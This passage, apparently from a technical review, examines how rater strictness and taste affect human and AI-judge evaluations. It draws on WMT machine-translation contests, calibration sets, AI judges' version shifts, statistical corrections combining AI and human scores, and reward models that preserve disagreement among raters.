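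In 2019, WMT began to show raters whole documents so that they could judge sentences in context. There were ten or more systems, and documents were often longer than ten segments, so a task could no longer include all the systems. For much of the data, the organizers also computed the mean and standard deviation separately for each task, because they had recorded which task each score came from but not which rater gave it.

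In an example from Knowles, a sentence with a score of 50 gets a z-score of 0 when the task's scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75. The same 50 gets +0.39 if the other scores are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100. The rater may have been equally strict in all three tasks but seen a terrible translation in the second and a superb one in the third. A system that often shares tasks with strong competitors therefore gets lower z-scores.

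If z-scores removed only strictness, deleting one system from the data would not reorder the rest. Knowles tested this on contests from 2018 to 2020:

| Deleted from the data | Rankings that changed, isolated sentences | Rankings that changed, documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

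Many of these changes were swaps between systems ranked close together, so they don't mean that most of the published rankings were badly wrong. But some changed whether one system was significantly better than another. In the English–German contest of 2020, Knowles kept the raw scores of two systems the same and lowered only those of the human translations. Depending on the size of the reduction, the first system ranked significantly above the second, significantly below it, or above or below it without a significant difference.

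This is consistent with the gains in the simulations by Riley and colleagues. Their unbalanced assignments were random, and every study included all the systems' versions of each document, so a rater's mix of systems usually differed from the average only by chance. At WMT, a rater's mean often came from a single task with a few documents. Z-scores are reasonable when each rater sees a large and similar mix, but developers also need them least in that case.

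### What calibration sets revealed

Knowles suggested computing each rater's mean and standard deviation on a shared calibration set. In 2022 the WMT organizers collected such sets for six language pairs, with up to 100 segments each. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) analyzed the results for the 8 to 17 raters per language pair who also did other work in the contest.

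All raters for a language pair saw the same translations in the same order, but they used the 0–100 slider very differently. One English–Japanese rater never gave less than 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Z-scores can correct for that, but not for differences in the shape of the score distribution. Some raters gave mostly extreme scores and others mostly middling ones. One used the slider as a coarse scale, putting nearly all scores close to 33, 67 or 100, where it had tick marks.

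Another rater gave every segment a score between 83 and 87. The standard deviation of those scores is about 0.8, so a z-score would turn a one-point difference into 1.3 standard deviations. Knowles and Lo note that one point on such a slider may be only six pixels wide. For this rater, standardizing would give tiny mouse movements as much weight as another rater's considered judgments.

Raters also disagreed about which translations were better. Among the English–Japanese raters, the median rank correlation between two people's scores was 0.25, with a range of −0.10 to 0.69. The medians for the other language pairs ranged from 0.14 to 0.48. With correlations this low, offsets account for only part of the disagreement.

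Two findings favor calibration sets. First, on visual inspection, raters' later scores had much the same range and shape as their calibration scores, so a short test does reveal lasting habits. Second, standardizing task by task can reorder a rater's own scores, while using a single mean and standard deviation per rater preserves their order. Knowles and Lo found that the rank correlation between a person's raw and task-standardized scores was usually above 0.9 but could be as low as 0.76.

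Strictness also depended partly on the surrounding text. WMT had inserted deliberately damaged sentences into some documents to catch careless raters. Intact sentences after a damaged one scored 1.9 points lower on average than the same sentences in the undamaged document. Intact sentences before any damage showed no such drop. The effect was small and did not appear in the English–Japanese data, but it suggests that an offset calculated from a calibration set of good translations may not be exactly right for a batch of bad ones. Knowles and Lo recommend deliberately choosing calibration items that cover the range of quality the raters will meet.

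The share of a rater's work spent on calibration depends on how many segments they grade afterwards. The median English–Chinese rater graded 3,600 more segments, so a calibration set of 100 took up less than 3% of their work. For the median English–Japanese rater, who graded 800 more, it took up 11%.

In the example with ten separate raters per model, suppose each of the 20 people also grades 100 calibration items, with the same noise as before, and we subtract their estimated offsets. Ignoring tastes, the standard error falls from 0.23 to 0.063. This takes 2,000 additional ratings, as many as the original evaluation used. Sharing the raters reduces the standard error to 0.045 without any additional ratings. A calibration set therefore makes most sense when sharing is impossible, for instance because the models arrive months apart.

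### Current practice at WMT

WMT has since moved away from z-scores in its official results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which every rater completed the same control task once. The organizers used this task to replace damaged sentences, which they considered costly and unreliable. They say the data can be used to model each rater's bias, but the official ranking averages the raw scores. Raters worked on tasks that took about an hour and contained output from several systems, and each segment received two ratings.

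A paired test compares two systems' scores on the same segments. Strictness cancels within a pair only if the same people gave both scores. Including outputs from several systems in one task makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

English–Japanese had 40 raters and English–Chinese had 39, while English–Czech and Czech–German had one each. With a single rater, differences in strictness between raters cannot affect the ranking, but the ranking depends entirely on that person's taste. The correlation between raters on the control task was 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic, which had three raters. The Arabic correlation may be high partly because the systems' scores differed so widely, from 0.9 to 78.5. These gaps arose in part because many systems produced standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect.

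The Serbian results show a kind of strictness that would remain even if the same raters scored every system. The organizers had asked for Cyrillic script, but four of the systems wrote in Latin script, which Serbian speakers also read easily. Raters marked every word as an error in some of these translations, yet gave them scores ranging from 10 to 90. A rater who penalizes the wrong script heavily is harsh toward those four systems and normal toward the others, so this strictness counts as a taste in the formulas above, not an offset.

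For the next contest, WMT (2026) announced that one of the year's largest changes would be contrastive human evaluation, in which raters see several systems' outputs together. It also planned "dynamic sampling" so that people could judge every submitted system except obviously broken ones. Even if such a scheme gives some systems more ratings than others, it can keep strictness out of the ranking, provided each rater contributes the same share of every system's ratings.

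### Several outputs on one screen

Knowles and Lo consider it infeasible to give one person every system's version of a document, because raters would tire of reading nearly identical sentences. The raters in the study by Riley and colleagues graded up to 15 versions of each document, so professionals can do it, but that study didn't measure how the repetition affected them.

Showing several versions at once might reduce the burden, because the rater reads the source text only once per screen. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive ESA* with professional translators, who marked errors in English–Japanese translations and then scored each one from 0 to 100. The translations came from ten sources, one of them human, and each screen showed one to four versions. In every format, a rater who worked on a document saw all of its versions across several screens.

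| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two raters' scores | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 0.797 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which took 31% less time than showing one and gave the most stable results. Stability is the average rank correlation between the full results and results from part of the data. The time saving is much clearer than the gain in stability, which was about 0.01. Such a small gain is unsurprising because strictness already canceled out in all four formats.

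When several translations share a screen, a mediocre system can also look worse next to a brilliant one. Zouhar and colleagues found that this effect averaged only about half a point out of 100, and random grouping spreads it over all the systems. The format had a larger effect on scores overall, with all ten sources scoring between 2 and 11 points higher when raters saw two or more translations at once. The human translation gained more than most and rose from fifth place with one translation per screen to third with three. Scores from different formats are therefore not interchangeable, even if the raters are the same.

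### Bringing raters closer together

A developer can also try to reduce the differences between raters by making the rating form clearer. Knowles and Lo point out that WMT never told raters whether to use the whole slider or stay near the tick marks, so both habits were reasonable. Zouhar and colleagues tried a form that still showed one translation per screen but had a tutorial, steps of five points and a description of each range. For example, a score of 45 to 60 meant that the translation conveyed the main ideas but needed substantial revision. The average gap between two raters' scores fell only from 15.9 to 13.4 points.

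Some raters seem lenient because they miss errors. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave translators a completed set of error marks and asked them to correct it. Translators who reviewed their own marks kept more than 80% unchanged, but added new ones equal to 30% of the original number in Chinese–English and 41% in English–German. Translators who reviewed a colleague's marks made more changes. In English–German, two independent translators agreed on how two translations compared 57% of the time after one pass, and about 65% of the time after both sets of marks had been reviewed.

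The second pass doubles the number of times someone has to read each translation. Starting from an AI system's marks avoids this and still improved agreement between raters, but raters may keep marks that are wrong. When the researchers planted false errors among the marks, the English–German translators left a quarter of them in place on average, and one translator left 79%. Raters who trust the same AI system too much would agree with each other more without being more accurate.

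### How many raters, and how many ratings per item

The number of raters and the number of ratings per output are separate choices, so an evaluation can use fifty raters and still collect only one rating for each output.

The number of raters matters because tastes don't cancel. They contribute 2 × taste variance / J to the variance, so if tastes have a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes 50 raters to reduce their part of the standard error to 0.02. Developers rarely know the size of the tastes beforehand, but they can estimate the total error afterwards by subtracting each rater's average score for model B from their average for model A. The standard deviation of these gaps, divided by the square root of the number of raters, estimates the standard error from both tastes and noise. This treats the raters as a sample from a larger population, which is appropriate if the ranking should hold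 for people outside the study.

The best number of ratings per item depends on the purpose. Suppose the aim is to estimate the average gap between two models from a budget of B ratings per model. The models answer the same prompts, shared raters grade each answer K times, and we ignore tastes. The true gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt, and the noise now covers only variation between gradings of the same answer. With B / K prompts, the variance of the estimated average gap is

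(K × variance of the gap across prompts + 2 × noise variance) / B

Collecting more ratings per answer (a higher K) can only increase the standard error when the total number of ratings is fixed. If both standard deviations are 1 and the budget is 1,000 ratings per model, the standard error is 0.055 with one rating per answer and 0.084 with five. This is because repeated ratings average out only the noise in the ratings, while new prompts also average out the variation between prompts. In simulations by Riley and colleagues, rating a set of documents once also gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They caution that their raters were experts and that noisier tasks might turn out differently. Under the formula for a simple average with shared raters, one rating per answer is best at any level of noise, as long as new prompts are available and cost no more than repeated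 ratings.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) give almost the opposite advice and recommend more raters per item. They had a different goal: to test how closely a model's labels match those of a group of people, including how those people disagree. One rating of a borderline joke reveals little about whether people disagree about it. In simulations based on 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, measures that compare whole distributions of labels usually did best with 40 to 100 ratings per conversation. On a collection of possibly toxic comments, plain accuracy needed only one rating per comment.

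Earlier work on this trade-off, including Pandita and colleagues' own, treated the ratings of different items as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. Pandita and colleagues compared a model that imitated the human ratings with a copy in which they had scrambled 30% of the labels. With 5,000 ratings of the conversations, a test of accuracy that ignored who gave each rating had a p-value of 0.019. The p-value rose to 0.045 when the simulation kept each person's ratings together.

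People had rated the toxic comments in batches of 20. When the simulations kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The factor of five is rough because the simulations tried only a few sample sizes. The effect is in the same direction as in the example with separate raters, where ignoring the raters made the standard error look far too small.

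Several ratings per item are also necessary when each item needs a reliable score of its own. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, sets the number with the Spearman–Brown formula. If two people's ratings of the same drawing have a correlation of ρ, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A reliability of at least 0.75 requires k to be at least 3(1 − ρ)/ρ. With a correlation of 0.39, the value in an earlier collection of human-rated drawings, five ratings are enough. The benchmark's designers ran a pilot on 30 drawings and, to be cautious, used the lower end of the plausible range for the correlation. The formula then gave a minimum of 12 ratings per drawing for creativity and 8 for how recognizable the drawing was. They collected 12 per drawing for both questions, a total of 36,000 ratings per question for 3,000 drawings.

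## Replacing human raters with AI judges

Even a well-designed evaluation can need many human ratings. PainterBench needed 36,000 per question. AI judges are far cheaper. *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of AI essay graders, collected 110,571 scores for about $460, or less than half a cent each.

Using a single AI judge also eliminates variation between raters. The judge can grade every output of every system, so nobody has to estimate rater offsets or plan who grades what. Its grades are also fairly consistent when it grades the same output again. In the audit, 12 models graded each essay at least three times, and a single grading was enough for nine of them to reach a self-consistency of 0.80 out of 1.

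The judge's offset cancels when a developer compares two systems, as it does with shared human raters, but the judge's tastes don't. In the previous section's example, the tastes of ten people contributed a standard error of 0.045. If AI judges' tastes vary as much, a single judge contributes 0.14, however many outputs it grades. Asking the same judge several times won't reduce this error. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that panels made of repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated.

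When the score itself counts, choosing a judge also means choosing how strict the evaluation will be.

### How much AI judges differ

Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine AI models on a scale that 11,143 people had calibrated by answering ten questions about social media comments. They used the many-facet Rasch model and fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from the human answers. In their paper, "severity" means reluctance to call a comment hateful, so a model with low severity is strict with commenters.

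All nine models were more likely than the median human rater to call comments hateful. GPT-5.4 was closest to the human median, with a severity of −0.18 logits, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27. The 1.09-logit gap means Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers are about three times GPT-5.4's. If GPT-5.4 chose the more hateful answer 20% of the time, Llama would choose it 43% of the time.

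Across 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with an index of general capability, so more capable models tended to call fewer comments hateful. Capability leaves nearly three quarters of the variation in severity unexplained (1 − 0.52² = 0.73), so a developer can't infer a judge's strictness from its capability.

The models nevertheless ranked the comments in much the same order as people did. Sachdeva and Boudol built a second scale from the nine models' answers alone, and its scores for 5,990 comments had a rank correlation of 0.916 with the human scores. The models and the people differed more in how they used the individual questions. The models readily applied the general label "hate speech" but less readily marked a comment as dehumanizing people or calling for mass killing. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of each group marked a call for violence,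 but 75% of the people and only 11% of the models marked a call for genocide.

The thresholds between the models' five possible answers were also out of order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed well about violence (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758). High agreement between AI judges therefore doesn't show that their answers form a working scale.

The essay graders also differed widely. On 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam, scored from 0 to 1000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. The human scores are a doubtful standard because they came from practice websites that don't document their raters, but the 219-point spread between the models doesn't depend on them. On English essays, the spread between models was 15–33% of the score range, while two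 trained human raters differed by about 1%.

A judge's strictness on one task is a poor guide to its strictness on another. Of the nine models tested on hate speech, Llama 3.3 70B flagged it most readily, but it was the most lenient of the 12 that graded the Portuguese essays. It scored the English essays lower than the human raters did, by about 19% of the scoring range.

### What an update does to strictness

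The audit included five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness changed by more than chance would explain in all five:

| Update | Change in average score (0–1000 scale) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All the models ran on one company's platform, so changes in how the platform served them may have contributed.

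Peer review showed even larger shifts. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, using the conference's own form. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that Claude Opus rated on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points between version 4.6 and version 5.5. On 60 papers, the share fell by 53 points between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Running the same version twice on a smaller sample of 24 papers switched at most five of them between accept and reject. Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers didn't help. With that information, Opus 4.6 favored accepting 92% of the 24 papers and Opus 5.5 favored accepting 12%.

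The newer version may be stricter partly because it notices more flaws. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews and asked the models to rate papers from the remaining text. Using the newer version's critiques lowered the accept share by 35 percentage points. When reworded neutrally, these critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older version. Another AI model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older one's. But a reviewer that notices more flaws must still decide how many a good paper may have. Human reviewers of the same small sample gave an accepting score in 31% of their reviews, compared with 12% for Opus 5.5.

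Newer judges are sometimes more lenient. Two of the five updates in the audit raised scores, and in a pre-registered test on machine-learning research proposals, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found that Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. The update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 caused a worse problem, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so a developer who read only the comments might not have noticed.

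Zhang and Yang recommend a response that depends on how the new judge's scores differ from the old ones. If the new judge is only stricter or more lenient overall, the developer can adjust the scores. If it ranks items differently, no adjustment of the old scores will reproduce the new ones, so the new judge has to grade the old items again. If it no longer distinguishes between items, the developer shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 test gradings of a fixed set of items to find out which change has occurred.

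A shift in level alone takes less grading to detect. In the audit, grading the same 20 essays with both versions would have caught four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest needed about 100 essays. The developer has to make this comparison while the old version is still available, and one of the 12 models became inaccessible to the auditor during the study.

### How the prompt and the scale change the standard

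Developers can also change a judge's strictness by accident. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that was given a few worked examples in its prompt and then accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did. This raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal skew toward rejection left the judge close to the human consensus. The test covered only one judge, but balancing the examples is an easy precaution.

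The order of the questions can also affect an AI judge's answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers fell by nearly half. The effect was statistically significant only for the four least capable of the nine models.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three grading scales in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Six models and 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on every scale. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another. Agreement between the models' average and the students' average was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. These differences are small, and the best scale varied between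 tasks, so the results are weak evidence for always using 0–5.

The models' agreement with themselves varied more. After Li and colleagues converted all the scores to a common range, a model's scores on the three scales agreed closely for toxicity (0.949 on average) but less well for open-ended answers (0.740). Evaluations of open-ended answers that use different scales may therefore not be comparable, even with the same judge.

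### When agreement in ranking hides a difference in level

Developers often check an AI judge by correlating its scores with human ones. A correlation depends only on how far each score lies from its rater's average, so it doesn't detect overall strictness. If a judge gives every essay 100 points less than people do, its average is also 100 points lower, and the correlation is still 1. That is why the 12 essay graders could differ by 219 points in strictness while their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Similarly, Opus 4.6 and 5.5 ranked 57 conference papers much alike (a correlation of 0.73), but the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points.

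Such a difference matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed by the human score but failed by Nova Lite's. Subtracting Nova Lite's average error, measured on 100 essays with human scores, reduced this share to 10%. But another 16% of essays now passed despite failing by the human score, so the judge still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong.

Safety thresholds have the same weakness. Suppose a developer releases a model only if an AI judge flags at most 2% of its answers as harmful. If one judge flags 1.5%, a judge with three times the odds of flagging would flag about 4%, and the same model would fail.

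Changing the AI judge can also distort comparisons over time. If a school graded one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and equally good essays the next year with Sonnet 4.6, the average score would fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

When a judge only ranks items within separate groups, its rankings don't show whether the items in one group are better than those in another. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rank documents for each of many search queries and answer five yes/no questions about every document, such as whether it directly answers the query. Because the questions were the same for all queries, they could use the answers to put the rankings on one scale without changing the order within any query. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade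 rose from 0.538 to 0.795.

Correcting for strictness doesn't make AI judges interchangeable with human raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted separate rater models to the scores that eight human raters and 17 AI judges gave the same 1,600 news summaries. After the correction, the two groups' estimates of quality had a correlation of only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the comparison was limited to the three human experts and the seven largest AI judges.

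The AI judges and people also found different cases hard to judge, meaning that their ratings were unusually far from the rater model's predictions. Judging whether a summary was consistent with its article was hard for the AI judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the AI judges and 57% for people. All the AI judges were small open-weight models, so stronger ones may resemble people more.

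### Correcting AI scores with human ones

A developer can keep the cheap AI scores and have people grade a random sample of the same outputs to measure the judge's error. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents this as an alternative to building a better judge. In the version that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyzes, the estimate is

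corrected average = AI average on all outputs − average of (AI score − human score) on the sample

Suppose an AI judge approves 70% of 10,000 outputs. On a random sample of 200, it approves 72% and people approve 60%. The judge is 12 points too lenient by the human standard, so the corrected approval rate is 58%.

The precision of this estimate depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual outputs:

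variance = variance of AI scores / number of AI scores + variance of (AI score − human score) / sample size

If the AI judge and the human raters disagree on 14% of the sample, the standard error of the combined estimate is 2.6 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give 3.5 points, and matching the combined estimate would take about 370 human labels. If the disagreement is 22%, with the same 12-point difference in leniency, the standard error is 3.2 points and the AI scores add little. A judge that is far too lenient can therefore be more useful than one that has the right average but makes scattered mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar comparison for another correction method and finds that AI scoring beats human labels alone only under certain combinations of error rates.

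*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives the AI scores less weight when they help less. In its simulations, standard tests on uncorrected AI scores produced false positives, while tests on corrected scores kept to their intended error rate. With very few human labels, the correction can do worse than using those labels alone, so the accompanying software requires at least 15.

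*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to training on comparisons. It uses pairs that have both AI and trusted labels to estimate how much the AI labels distort the training objective, then subtracts the distortion. In a test on movie reviews, the corrected model's text was more positive than the starting model's 93% of the time, compared with 84% for simply mixing the two kinds of label and 96% for using trusted labels throughout. However, the test simulated the AI judge's errors by flipping 40% of the labels at random, and its trusted labels came from another AI model. Random flips don't reproduce the consistent biases of real judges, such as a preference for long answers.

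Even a perfect correction only recovers the average that the people who graded the sample would have given. If they are stricter than most raters, the corrected score will be too low. A small sample makes this worse because a developer may give it to only a few people. Suppose individual approval rates have a standard deviation of about 6 points, as in the earlier example of raters who each judged 100 items, and two people split the sample of 200. Differences in strictness then contribute a standard error of about 4.5 points, more than the 2.6 points from sampling. Dividing the same sample among 20 people would reduce the 4.5 points to 1.4.

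## The case for keeping differences between raters

The corrections described so far treat a rater's distance from the average as error. That makes sense when a rater has misread the instructions, but people also disagree about what AI systems should do, and a strict rater may be correctly applying a different standard. Correcting for strictness imposes the average standard on everyone's ratings, usually without anyone saying so or deciding whose average to use.

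Suppose a developer is building a filter for hateful comments. Raters score how harmful each comment is from 0 to 4, so strict raters give higher numbers, and the filter blocks any comment that averages at least 2.5. A fifth of the raters belong to the group that the comments target. They give a typical comment a 3 and everyone else gives it a 2, so the average is 2.2. If the gap is the same on every comment, subtracting each rater's offset changes every rating of this comment to 2.2, and the filter lets it through.

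The correction helps here by making the filter consistent. With one rater per comment and no correction, the filter would block this comment one time in five, depending on who rated it. With the correction, the filter always lets the comment through. But if at least half of the raters had belonged to the targeted group, the corrected filter would always have blocked it. The developer therefore set the policy by recruiting these raters, although nobody may have thought of it as a policy decision.

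### Who rates harm more strictly

In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied the hate speech dataset that Sachdeva and Boudol later used to test AI models. They fitted many-facet Rasch models to ratings of about 50,000 comments by about 10,000 people. After accounting for each comment's estimated hatefulness, they found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group. They chose not to call this bias, because the word suggests that these raters deviate from a correct answer.

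The collection's hate speech score nevertheless adjusts for each rater's severity, as *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes. Anyone who trains a filter on that score adopts the standard of the pool's average rater. That standard depends on who is in the pool, and Sachdeva and colleagues cite research showing that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a common source of labels, skew white and male.

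Group differences also appear in ratings of toxic comments. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), pools of African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments differently from control pools in several cases but not all. Models trained on the smaller datasets from these pools could outperform models trained on larger datasets from randomly assigned raters, though any such comparison depends on whose labels count as correct in the test.

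Still, a person's demographic group is a poor guide to their individual standard. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) analyzed the 0-to-100 harm ratings that Raj later used to test shrinkage. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. Race alone did not predict the ratings. Demographic and psychological traits together explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits. Traits could not have explained a large share, because most of the variation is between prompts, but a developer who knew only a rater's group would still know little about that rater's threshold.

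### Different numbers or different thresholds

Two raters can differ in their average harm scores for different reasons. Suppose Ana averages 3 and Ben averages 2 on the same comments. They may agree about which comments a website should remove, with Ana writing 3 where Ben writes 2. Or they may both use 3 to mean "remove this", but Ana thinks more comments deserve removal. Subtracting their offsets is right in the first case because it puts their scores on the same scale, but in the second case it erases a disagreement about harm.

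Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, use a model that makes the problem clear. Each rater has one function that turns an item's true severity into perceived severity, and another that turns perceived severity into a score:

true severity → perceived severity → score

If Ana gives high scores, she may perceive more harm or may use higher numbers for the same perceived harm. The data contain only the scores, which both explanations can fit equally well, so more ratings of the same kind won't show which is right. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports the same limit in a study of hate speech ratings. People of different ages and personalities answered the questions in different patterns, but those patterns did not directly show how their beliefs about hate speech differed.

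The developer needs a different kind of question, such as whether the website should remove the comment. Fixed examples also help. Li and colleagues told their raters that a question about the weather in Seattle was a 0 and a request for help with trafficking children was a 100. These examples define the ends of the scale, but people can still disagree about what a 50 means.

### Raters who look unreliable by one standard and not by another

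Mishra and colleagues tested how well different groups' scores track severity. In one of their two datasets, crowd raters scored AI-generated images from 0 to 4 for harm, and expert raters marked the same images safe or unsafe under detailed guidelines. The researchers grouped the crowd raters by ethnicity, age and gender, and calculated two measures for each group. One shows whether images are more likely to be unsafe, by some reference standard, with each step up the group's scale. The other shows how well the group's scores separate unsafe images from safe ones.

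Which groups did worst depended on whose labels the raters were checked against. Against the experts' labels, Latinx and East Asian groups did worst on the step-by-step measure, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. Against the rest of the crowd's labels, Black groups did worst on both measures. A developer would therefore have flagged Black raters as the least reliable when checking against the crowd, but not when checking against the experts.

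Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines cover harms to marginalized groups that the crowd as a whole overlooks. They didn't test this directly, but it is consistent with their finding that Black and Latinx raters matched the experts' labels most closely on images that raised concerns about bias. They say developers should not use the measures to exclude groups.

But the measures don't fully separate what raters see from how they use the scale. A group that never gives a 1 or a 3 will score lower on the step-by-step measure even if it agrees with the reference about which images are worse. Low values are therefore a reason to look at the images and talk to the raters, as Mishra and colleagues recommend.

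### How much disagreement small panels hide

Raters disagree about more than harm. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs of answers. Raters often split, and for some pairs they chose every option from "strongly prefer the first" to "strongly prefer the second" about equally often.

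Most preference data has too few raters per item to show how divided people are. Jiang and colleagues describe three raters per item as typical of existing datasets. If the public is evenly split between two answers, a panel of three will be unanimous a quarter of the time. If a fifth of people hold a minority view, just over half of such panels will include nobody who holds it.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the average human scores with the scores of six reward models and four AI judges. The match was substantially worse for answers on which people disagreed most. Some of that drop is probably statistical, because answers that split raters widely tend to have averages near the middle of the scale, and a narrow range of averages lowers any correlation. But a reward model that gives each answer a single number can't represent a split, because an answer that everyone finds mediocre may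 get the same score as one that half the raters love and half hate.

### A reward model for each person

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, consider a pair of answers that splits the public 51 to 49. A system that always gives the majority's choice disappoints 49% of people every time, and one that picks at random disappoints everybody about half the time. A system that knows who is asking can do better than both by giving each person the answer they are likely to prefer.

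They give each person a separate reward made from shared ingredients:

reward for person h = weight<sub>h1</sub> × feature<sub>1</sub> + weight<sub>h2</sub> × feature<sub>2</sub> + …

The system uses comparisons by many raters to learn features that describe an answer and are the same for everyone. For each new user, it keeps those features fixed and learns only the weights, which describe that person.

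Suppose there are two features, helpfulness and harm, and someone asks about a dangerous drug. A full answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm of 2, while a refusal has 0 for both. A person with weights of 1 and −1 gives the full answer a reward of 1 and, under the Bradley-Terry model, prefers it to the refusal 73% of the time. A stricter person with weights of 1 and −2 gives it −1 and prefers it 27% of the time. A constant offset would cancel in this comparison. The stricter threshold for harm survives because one of the options is a refusal. (Real learned features need not match qualities that have names.)

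The method requires a code, which can be anonymous, that links each rater's comparisons, a few comparisons from each new user, and many raters. Barreto and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error that shrinks toward zero as the number of raters grows, but not if the developer only collects more comparisons from the same people. When all raters agree, an individual reward model has no advantage over an ordinary one and may need more data.

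Raj's shrinkage method also adapts to individuals, but it pulls its estimates for people with few ratings toward the majority. Barreto and colleagues let a new user's weights on the shared features differ from those of every rater in the training data, as long as the features capture what that user cares about.

### An ensemble that matches the spread of opinion

Developers who don't know which rater made which comparison can still preserve the overall split. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models, together called an ensemble, so that their votes match the raters' votes. If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, then 70% of the reward models, counted by their weights, should prefer A too. The measure of error is

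average over pairs of (share of reward models preferring A − share of raters preferring A)²

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble of models can come close to the true split. Guaranteeing a typical gap half as large takes about four times as many models. The developer needs several raters per pair, because one vote gives little information about a 70–30 split, but doesn't need rater codes or demographic groups.

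The ensemble can't show which combinations of views individual raters hold. Suppose half the raters object to an answer about drugs and half object to an answer about weapons. The same people may object to both, or each person may object to exactly one. The share of raters objecting to each answer is the same in both cases, so the ensemble could contain a combination of opinions that no actual rater holds.

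Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can drop reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of accuracy. This guards against extreme views. But the test only counts disagreements, so it could also remove a small minority's standard, even if they have good reasons for it.

An ensemble of models, each trained on a different reward, can offer users a range of answers or let them choose a model. It can also pick a model at random for each request, but this is risky for dangerous questions. If 30% of the models would answer such a question, someone who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. Halpern and colleagues accept that a single shared standard may be appropriate for safety.

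### Choosing an average openly

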